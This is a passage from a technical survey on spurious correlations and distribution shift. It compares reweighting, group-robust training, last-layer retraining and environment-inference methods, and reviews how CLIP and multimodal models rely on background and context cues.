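In small samples, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size, which helps explain why it did worse than least squares with 1,000 observations. SVI had the lowest error in both columns. It gained most of its advantage in the first round, so much of the advantage came from selecting features and refitting, and less from protecting the correlations among stable features.

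SVI is less dependable when the noisy features are also strongly correlated with one another. Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the SVI paper, tested it with correlations of 0.7 within both groups of features. With 1,000 samples and strong selection bias, its average error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares. With 2,000 samples it fell to 0.458, while least squares stayed at 0.602.

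SVI and the other methods were trained on census data from white women to predict who had a high income. They all did about equally well on women of other races. They all did worse on men, but SVI's accuracy fell least.

### Averaging several sets of weights

SAWA, the weight averaging method proposed by Yu and colleagues, is a simpler remedy than SVI. They prove that if a slightly stricter version of DWR has any solution, it has infinitely many once there are more than $p(p+1)/2 + 1$ samples for $p$ features (more than 56 samples for ten features). Any average of these solutions is also a solution, so averaging doesn't bring back the correlations.

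Averaging also evens out the weights. Because squaring is convex, the mean square of the averaged weights can't exceed the average of the ten mean squares. DWR's original penalty on squared weights has the same purpose, but averaging has no effect where that penalty makes the solution unique. SAWA is therefore most useful when the penalty is absent or weak.

The expected error of $K$ averaged sets has three parts: the squared bias, the variance divided by $K$, and a term that depends on how similar the sets are. Averaging does not change the bias. In the simulations, averaging more than ten sets brought little further gain.

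Averaging helped much more in some settings than in others. With correlations of 0.7 in both groups, strong bias and 1,000 samples, it only lowered DWR's error from 0.861 to 0.853. The largest gains came with neural networks that were too small for the true function. With 25,000 samples and the strongest bias, these networks had an average error of 0.498 with ordinary training, 0.469 with SRDO, and 0.201 with SRDO and averaging. SVI's nonlinear version had an error of only 0.126 without averaging and 0.121 with it.

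Yu and colleagues trained models on census records from Alabama or South Carolina and tested them on the other 49 states. Averaging improved each reweighting method on all five prediction tasks. It also reduced errors on a version of Colored MNIST, where colour depends on the label, as in the two-bit example. The comparison there is with the same methods without averaging, so the result doesn't contradict the limit on weights that depend only on $X$.

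### Starting from one known stable feature

A different way to save samples is to select features without learning any weights. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Prediction with Leveraging Seed Variable*, assume that the analyst already knows one cause of the response, the seed $C_0$. They then test each other feature $X_i$ for independence from the seed given the response:

$$X_i \perp C_0 \mid Y.$$

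Two causes of the same response generally fail this test. If either smoke or steam can set off an alarm, learning that there was no smoke once it has sounded makes steam more likely. A noisy feature passes the test if it has no causal link to the causes and correlates with $Y$ only because somebody selected the samples by comparing the feature with $Y$. The method discards the features that look most independent of the seed. It needs one test per feature, whereas ICP needs one per subset, and it remains valid when some causes are unrecorded.

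This works for the two-bit example, which reweighting by $X$ can't repair. There, $S$ and $V$ are independent given $Y$, so with $S$ as the seed, the test correctly identifies $V$ as noisy. But if $V$ is linked to the stable features, as when a district influences diets, it will generally depend on the seed given $Y$, and the test can mistake it for a cause. The proof also doesn't rule out the opposite error, mistaking a cause for a noisy feature, because it relies on a lemma that shows two causes are dependent given $Y$ in at least one distribution that fits the causal diagram, not in all of them.

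Kuang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated samples with one unstable feature, and chose the seed using an estimate of each feature's causal effect. The table shows each method's average error after feature selection, with the stability error in brackets.

| Features | Lasso | Global balancing | Seed variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.988 (0.501) | 0.611 (0.191) | 0.410 (0.026) |
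| 20 | 1.056 (0.545) | 1.034 (0.520) | 0.827 (0.097) |
| 80 | 1.184 (0.626) | 1.174 (0.620) | 1.030 (0.200) |

Global balancing lost nearly all its advantage over the lasso as the number of features grew. With 80 features, it ranked the unstable feature first or second on average, whereas the seed method ranked it about 53rd. The comparison favours the seed method because the simulation selected samples by $Y$ itself. The seed method's theory requires this kind of selection, while the theory of balancing assumes it doesn't happen. When selection also depended on some of the noisy features that were linked to causes, all the methods did worse and the seed method's lead shrank by more than half.

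On the voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, the lasso and other correlation-based methods predicted better than the seed method for the group of patients that supplied the training data, but worse for the other three groups.

### Deep networks

A photograph has no list of features to decorrelate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore reweight the images so that the features inside a neural network become independent. Their method, StableNet, passes each internal feature through several random functions of the form

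$$h(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + \phi),$$

with $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. It then looks for weights that make the covariances between the transformed features as small as possible. Unlike DWR's covariances, these can detect nonlinear dependence such as that between $S$ and $S^2$. Five functions per feature were enough in practice.

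StableNet trains on small batches of images, and one batch has too few images to estimate the dependence between features. It therefore keeps running averages of the features and weights from earlier batches, and uses them when learning the weights for the current batch. Without these averages, the results varied noticeably from run to run.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with RSC, a regularisation method, and with ordinary training of ResNet-18, the small network from the dog-breed experiment. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the test style is absent from training. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The last rows use digits on backgrounds and a simpler network.

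| Test | Ordinary training | RSC | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, equal mix of training styles | 79.9% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| PACS, one style dominant | 72.9% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, one collection dominant | 61.5% | 64.3% | 68.0% |
| Digits, random backgrounds | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Digits, 95% on a misleading background | 66.1% | 65.1% | 75.5% |

StableNet helped most when the training data were unbalanced and barely helped when the backgrounds were random. We would expect this if it works by weakening accidental correlations. RSC did slightly better than StableNet when the styles were equally mixed.

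The theorems by Xu and colleagues don't directly apply to these networks, because they assume fixed features, while StableNet's features change during training, and because most of these tasks have more than two classes. Making internal features independent helps only if the network represents the animal and the background separately. If one feature responds to both, reweighting the images can't separate them.

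Other groups have since built the idea into larger systems. Wu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RE-SORT*, use similar weights to predict clicks on recommendations, including in a Tencent dataset of about a billion records. They report state-of-the-art accuracy, but their system also has a new network design, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) learns decorrelating weights in an inner loop and uses them to evaluate sets of features for tabular data.

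## Can balancing the data help when the noisy feature is known or can be guessed?

In the two-bit example, $S$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time and $V$ agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time in the first training environment. Reweighting the data can fix this example if the weights depend on $Y$ and $V$, but not if they depend only on the features. Computing weights from $Y$ and $V$ requires knowing $V$ for every training example, or at least guessing it well.

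The usual approach divides the examples into groups, one for each combination of $Y$ and $V$. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any group. A model that predicts from $V$ alone has an average accuracy of 90% here and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Giving every group the same weight

Each of the two groups where $V$ agrees with $Y$ contains 45% of the examples, and each of the other two contains 5%. The weights

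$$w(y, v) = \frac{1}{4\,P(y, v)}$$

multiply the common examples by 0.56 and the rare ones by 5, so that every group has a quarter of the total weight. Half of the weighted examples with $V=1$ then have $Y=1$, and $V$ alone predicts nothing. The weights don't change how $S$ is distributed within a group, so $S$ still agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time in all four. Therefore

$$\tilde P(Y=1 \mid S=1, V=0) = \tilde P(Y=1 \mid S=1, V=1) = 0.75.$$

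A model trained on the weighted data follows $S$ and is right 75% of the time in every environment, including the test environment. The weights reduce the effective sample size to 36% of the original.

Balancing the groups can also introduce an error. Suppose that $S$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time and that $V$ is a copy of $S$ with 10% of its values flipped at random. $V$ adds nothing once $S$ is known, so $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$ is 0.75 whatever the value of $V$. After balancing, this probability is 0.56 when $V=1$ and 0.88 when $V=0$. A model trained on the balanced data classifies cases as well as before, but its probabilities are wrong because it treats $V=1$ as evidence against $Y=1$. This doesn't happen if $S$ determines $Y$ completely, which is roughly true of clear photographs of animals.

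### Waterbirds and the worst group

The standard test of these methods is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

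| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on each background. This makes tuning easier than usual, since a random tenth of the training data would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset to study group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

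$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ for the number of examples in group $g$. The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group.

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Pick a group at random and an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
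4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by $q_g$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Training puts more weight on groups with high losses. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution, but Sagawa and colleagues show by a counterexample that such weights do not always exist for a non-convex model such as a neural network.

Group DRO needs unusually strong regularisation. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds for ResNet50, a common image network.

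| Settings | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, the network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which is optimal for both objectives, so Group DRO has little to correct. A penalty 10,000 times the usual one stops the network from fitting every example. Ordinary training then fits the larger groups and leaves a high loss on the smallest, while Group DRO has to keep all four losses low. On CelebA, celebrity photographs where hair colour is the response and gender is the noisy feature, both methods got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group (blond men) with standard settings. With a strong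 penalty, ordinary training got 37.8% and Group DRO got 86.7%.

Small groups still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group of Waterbirds and 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

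A rough guess at the noisy feature can be enough. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling. This raised the number of groups from four to 64, but group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original groups was still 78.9%.

### Discarding data

A simpler option is to cut every group to the size of the smallest. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares this with Group DRO and with reweighting, which here means sampling all groups equally often. It tests the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language tasks. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the noisy feature is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments,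 the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the noisy feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
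| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Subsampling had the highest accuracy on Waterbirds, even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 training images. The network had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection. On MultiNLI, subsampling did much worse than Group DRO. Only about 7% of MultiNLI examples contain a negation word, so the noisy feature does limited damage, and cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest discards 96% of the data.

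Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO. In theory, this is because long training of a linear classifier approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Positive weights don't change that classifier, but removing examples can, because it can change which ones are nearest. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups by discarding data helps a max-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

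In the first row of the table, ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the earlier experiment with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Some of the benefit usually credited to a training method may therefore come from choosing its settings with group labels.

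### Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers have many layers that compute features and a last layer that takes a weighted sum of them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the noisy feature often harms predictions through the last layer's weights. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with every bird on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

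Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), leaves the features alone.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. From held-out data with group labels, take equally many examples of each group.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

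DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are close to Group DRO's, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Reusing the training data in step 2 works less well, probably because the network already fits those examples almost perfectly.

DFR can succeed only if the network has learned the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles described earlier, with the digit as the noisy feature. A new last layer could recognise the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when the digit always matched.

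A feature that responds to both the object and its surroundings also causes difficulty. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images for retraining and testing.

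| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst under ordinary training. But a different group is worst after retraining, so worst-group accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%. The original network was also at least as accurate on malignant lesions with a patch as on those without, which suggests that its main problem was the rarity of malignant lesions. Some of the features that DFR kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and reweighting the last layer cannot separate these two responses.

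### Generating new backgrounds

Weighting and subsampling can only use the combinations of noisy feature and response that the data contain. Image generators can supply the missing ones. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses a generator to randomise the backgrounds of images.

1. Find the object with a detection model and trace its outline with a segmentation model.
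2. Have an image generator fill in everything outside the outline, once for each of four written descriptions. For Waterbirds, two describe water and two describe land.
3. Paste the original object back, and discard any image where the detector can no longer find it.
4. Train the network to give similar internal features to images of the same object on different backgrounds.
5. Train it to classify, first with equal weight on every group and then with Group DRO.

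Keeping each original image with its four variants lowers the share of Waterbirds images with a matching background from 95% to 59%. In the new images, the background is also unrelated to the bird's other features, because every bird gets the same set of new backgrounds. Balancing the groups does not guarantee this.

The table compares worst-group accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs. In training, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, but in the test both are beside shelves. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves in settings absent from training.

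| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% (0.5) | 61.3% (3.4) | 74.9% (1.8) |
| Group DRO | 91.6% (1.3) | 67.1% (3.5) | 76.1% (1.5) |
| DFR | 92.3% (0.4) | 72.8% (0.6) | 87.3% (3.9) |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% (0.3) | 81.7% (2.2) | 87.4% (3.8) |

Generated backgrounds clearly helped on MetaShift, but on the other two datasets the differences from DFR are well within the variation between runs. Waterbirds leaves little room to distinguish methods, since Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% in 2019 in their most thoroughly tuned comparison. DDB, a 2025 method that uses a generator to change the object instead of the background, got 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift.

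When Yadav and colleagues skipped step 4, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below that of DFR without any generated images, so the new images were not enough by themselves. The method also requires knowing that the background is the problem, and pasting would not remove a noisy feature that overlaps the object, such as a watermark across a bird.

### Upweighting the errors of a first model

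Labelling the noisy feature in every training example is expensive. A model that relies on this feature tends to make mistakes where the feature is misleading, so its errors can stand in for the labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this idea in a two-stage method, *Just Train Twice* (JTT).

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model on data in which those examples appear $\lambda$ times and all others once.

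In the two-bit example, the first model follows $V$ and is wrong on 10% of the examples. Repeating these examples nine times ($\lambda = 9$) balances the groups exactly. The second model still follows $V$ if $\lambda$ is below 3, follows $S$ if $\lambda$ is between 3 and 27, and predicts the opposite of $V$ if $\lambda$ is above 27. The right range depends on how often $V$ agrees with $Y$, which someone without group labels doesn't know.

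JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The errors on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19% of the errors but about 1% of the training set. When Liu and colleagues replaced every error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed (86%). JTT therefore seems to work by approximately rebalancing the groups, rather than because the particular images it selects are useful.

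JTT still needs some group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small labelled set can be enough, since JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when tuned with 119 labelled validation images. But Idrissi and colleagues found almost no advantage over ordinary training when both were tuned equally carefully with group labels. Worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% for JTT and 73.5% for ordinary training across the four datasets.

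### Inferring the environments

Researchers can also use a flawed first model to divide the data into artificial environments, which invariance methods such as IRM can then compare. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel call their version EIIL in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020).

1. Train an ordinary model as a reference.
2. Keep it fixed and search for the division of the training data into two environments that makes its IRM penalty as large as possible.
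3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

If the reference model follows $V$, the most extreme division puts the examples where $V$ agrees with $Y$ in one environment and the rest in the other. In the two-bit example, $V$ then agrees with $Y$ 100% of the time in the first environment and never in the second, while $S$ agrees 75% of the time in both. This contrast is much stronger than in the original environments, which may be why EIIL did slightly better in the Colored MNIST test environment than IRM with the true environments (68.4% against 65.5%). On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups.

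EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the noisy feature, which is colour in Colored MNIST. Creager and colleagues varied the share of randomly flipped labels in this dataset, which is normally 25%. When fewer than 10% were flipped, shape predicted the training labels better than colour did. The reference model then relied on shape, and EIIL failed, although ordinary training did well.

More data would not remove this dependence, as the two-bit example shows. In the pooled training data, $S$ agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time, $V$ agrees 85% of the time, and the two are independent given $Y$. Pooling a different pair of environments would give exactly the same distribution if $V$ agreed 85% of the time in both, and $S$ agreed 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The stable feature would then be $V$ instead of $S$. No method that receives only the pooled features and responses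 can distinguish the two cases. Because EIIL's reference model relies on whichever feature predicts better, EIIL would keep $S$ in both cases, and in the second it would discard the stable feature.

*ZIN* (2022) proves that learning stable features from such pooled data is impossible in general without further assumptions or information. Its method uses additional variables $Z$, such as the date or place of each record. It learns a function of $Z$ alone that assigns examples to environments, choosing the division for which separate classifiers for each environment would improve most on a shared one. It also trains the shared classifier to make this improvement small. Since the division cannot depend directly on $Y$, the method can't sort the examples by whether $V$ agrees with $Y$. In the two-bit example, the date would be enough if the link between $V$ and $Y$ changed over time and the link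 between $S$ and $Y$ did not.

The missing information can also come from a related task. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, give the example of telling sheep from antelopes when data from several environments exist only for cows and camels. They train a classifier on cows and camels in one environment and apply it in another. The camel pictures it gets right tend to have different backgrounds from those it gets wrong, and they use this contrast to train a second network to represent backgrounds. They then use this network to cluster the pictures of sheep and antelopes, and apply Group DRO to the clusters. Over 12 pairs of tasks with artificial noisy features, average accuracy was 22.9 points higher than with the best alternative, and only 0.3 points lower than with direct access to the noisy feature.

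*SAFE*, by Mishra and Liu, responds to the impossibility result by giving sufficient conditions for identifying stable features without environment labels. Their algorithm selects the features directly instead of inferring environments first, and they report better accuracy in new environments than ordinary training and earlier invariance methods. The conditions are further assumptions, so they don't contradict that result. For the pooled two-bit data, any such conditions would have to exclude at least one of the two pairs of environments.

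## Do large pretrained models still rely on noisy features?

Large pretrained models still make errors because of noisy features, even though they learn from hundreds of millions of examples or more, including cows on beaches as well as cows on grass. Waterbirds, by comparison, has only a few thousand examples. A well-known test has probably overstated how many of these errors the models make, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the remedies described so far are still needed.

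A pretrained network can represent the cow separately from the grass even if its final predictor doesn't base its answer on the cow. Pretraining can therefore supply good features that the predictor doesn't use, as retraining the last layer showed on Waterbirds.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CLIP is a type of model that learns from images and their captions. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, and training brings their outputs close together when an image and a caption match. To classify an image $x$ without further training, the user writes a caption $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a vulture", and CLIP picks the closest one:

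$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_c)\big).$$

CLIP did much better than earlier networks on altered versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that these versions mainly target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. They built a test, CounterAnimal, to target CLIP's own weaknesses. Here $S$ is the animal's visible body, $V$ is the background, and $Y$ is the species. The two environments are photographs with common backgrounds and photographs with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. The change is a covariate shift because changing the background doesn't change the animal's species.

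Wang and colleagues took photographs from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which the accuracy of one CLIP model differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. That model recognised 98% of the polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass. The table compares this model with some of the other models.

| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop (points) |
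|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, and so did models trained on carefully filtered data. More data without better filtering helped little. For ViT-L/14, replacing LAION-400M with the much larger LAION-2B only reduced the drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points. The small drop for the ImageNet network is hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using a CLIP model's errors, and other CLIP models probably make similar errors.

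Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, put each object on plain grey, and had CLIP classify the one most likely to be the animal. For one CLIP model, the accuracy gap between photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained after the backgrounds were removed, so the animals in the uncommon-background photographs are probably harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose.

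*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced individual errors to parts of the image. The method hides one group of similar patches at a time and measures how much worse the image matches the predicted caption. By this measure, the background caused only 6% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7% on uncommon ones. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may understate the effect of the background. A jaguar's spots could contribute most to the match with "cheetah" while the grass makes "cheetah" score higher than "jaguar", and the method would attribute that error to the animal.

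Agarwal and colleagues varied only the background, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes on 20 backgrounds each. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 24 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. The background caused about 16% of the errors on these images. Larger models were more accurate overall but made background errors at about the same rate. The reported rates work out to about seven background errors per 100 images for each of three sizes of CLIP trained on LAION-2B.

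### Two misleading cues at once

The largest study of scale is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026). They tested 194 public image-text models, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The dataset has two noisy features, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. As with CounterAnimal, moving the car is a covariate shift. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

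| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model was 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower. The UrbanCars results included large changes in both directions, with 12 gains and 13 losses. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and second object both matched the label, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger models may therefore be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the label.

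The captions could explain some of these results. If they lead a model to classify too many cars as "urban", it will do badly on some group of country cars even if it ignores the background. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with a larger set of captions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing true members of a class from images with only a misleading cue. Increasing model size therefore helps in some tests, but not reliably.

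The benefit of filtered data is also uncertain. Sarridis and colleagues credit filtering with a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars, but that figure comes from comparing different kinds of models. A closer comparison is between DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which are filtered and unfiltered collections of the same size. Models trained on either collection had an average worst-group accuracy of 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the average was 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data.

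### Models that answer questions about images

Newer multimodal models combine an image encoder with a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for noisy features that mislead these models. For instance, a model may answer that it is raining when the picture shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. The sunlight is $S$, the umbrella is $V$ and the correct answer is $Y$. The environments are ordinary photographs and photographs with misleading cues, so this is again a covariate shift.

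Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators selected the errors that a noisy feature seemed to explain, which left 194. The final test uses 124 of these, each with ten generated images containing the same noisy feature. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of questions correctly on the generated images and 85% on ordinary questions. The other 14 models also did at least 30 percentage points worse on the generated images. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test consists of deliberately chosen hard cases. The annotators kept fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's original errors, so noisy features may explain only a small share of its mistakes.

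The same paper tested whether training on some noisy features protects a model against others. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real photographs after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. That dataset did not contain the misleading cues used in the test.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Misleading photographs | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
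| Real, misleading | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated, misleading | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The model clearly learned something that carries over to new cues. It may have partly learned to reject the most obvious answer, which would explain why it did worse on ordinary photographs than before.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for misleading cues. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, an object detector finds photographs with and without them, and a multimodal model is asked whether the object is present. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in photographs with the strongest cue and 67.6% in those without it. When the object was absent, the cue made the model 26 times as likely to answer that it was present. These figures overstate the typical effect because they use the cue with the largest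 effect for each object, but a comparison with random rankings suggests that the effects are not just chance.

### Good features and the predictor that uses them

Some of the best evidence that pretraining supplies good features comes from changing only the input. When Rubinstein and colleagues put the birds from Waterbirds on a plain grey background, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% without retraining. However, they used the true label to help locate the bird, and without it worst-group accuracy was only 86.8%. CLIP's features were good enough to recognise the birds, but locating them in the picture was still difficult.

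Other evidence suggests the features themselves are imperfect. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found a strong correlation between CLIP's accuracy on combinations of concepts and how often those concepts appeared together in its training data. The correlation persisted in multimodal models built on CLIP. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the image encoder relies on noisy cues even without the language model, so the language model is not the only source of the problem.

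A model can learn good features and still predict poorly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP lost much of its robustness when a new final layer, trained on ImageNet, replaced the captions. The image encoder was unchanged, so the loss must have come from the predictor. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that predictions made with captions can fail too. In telling spiders from crabs, CLIP correctly classified only 42% of the spiders on beaches, although the paper concludes that CLIP had learned stable features as well as shortcuts.

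By contrast, *From What to How* found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to noisy features. CLIP's training objective doesn't seem to be the reason. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset where each class had its own background colour in 80% of its images, and the CLIP objective gave no more robustness than ordinary training.

Changing the prompt can also make a model use information it would otherwise ignore. When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o about misleading features and asked it to describe them first, its accuracy on the real photographs rose from 16% to 42%. But Hosseini and colleagues found that naming the misleading cue in the prompt made no meaningful difference, so warnings don't always help.

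### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning can introduce a new noisy feature. Suppose most of the solved problems in a fine-tuning dataset share an accidental feature of wording. A problem's content is $S$, its wording is $V$, the correct answer is $Y$, and the environments are the fine-tuning data and later use. If only the wording changes between environments, this is a covariate shift, because the same problem still has the same answer.

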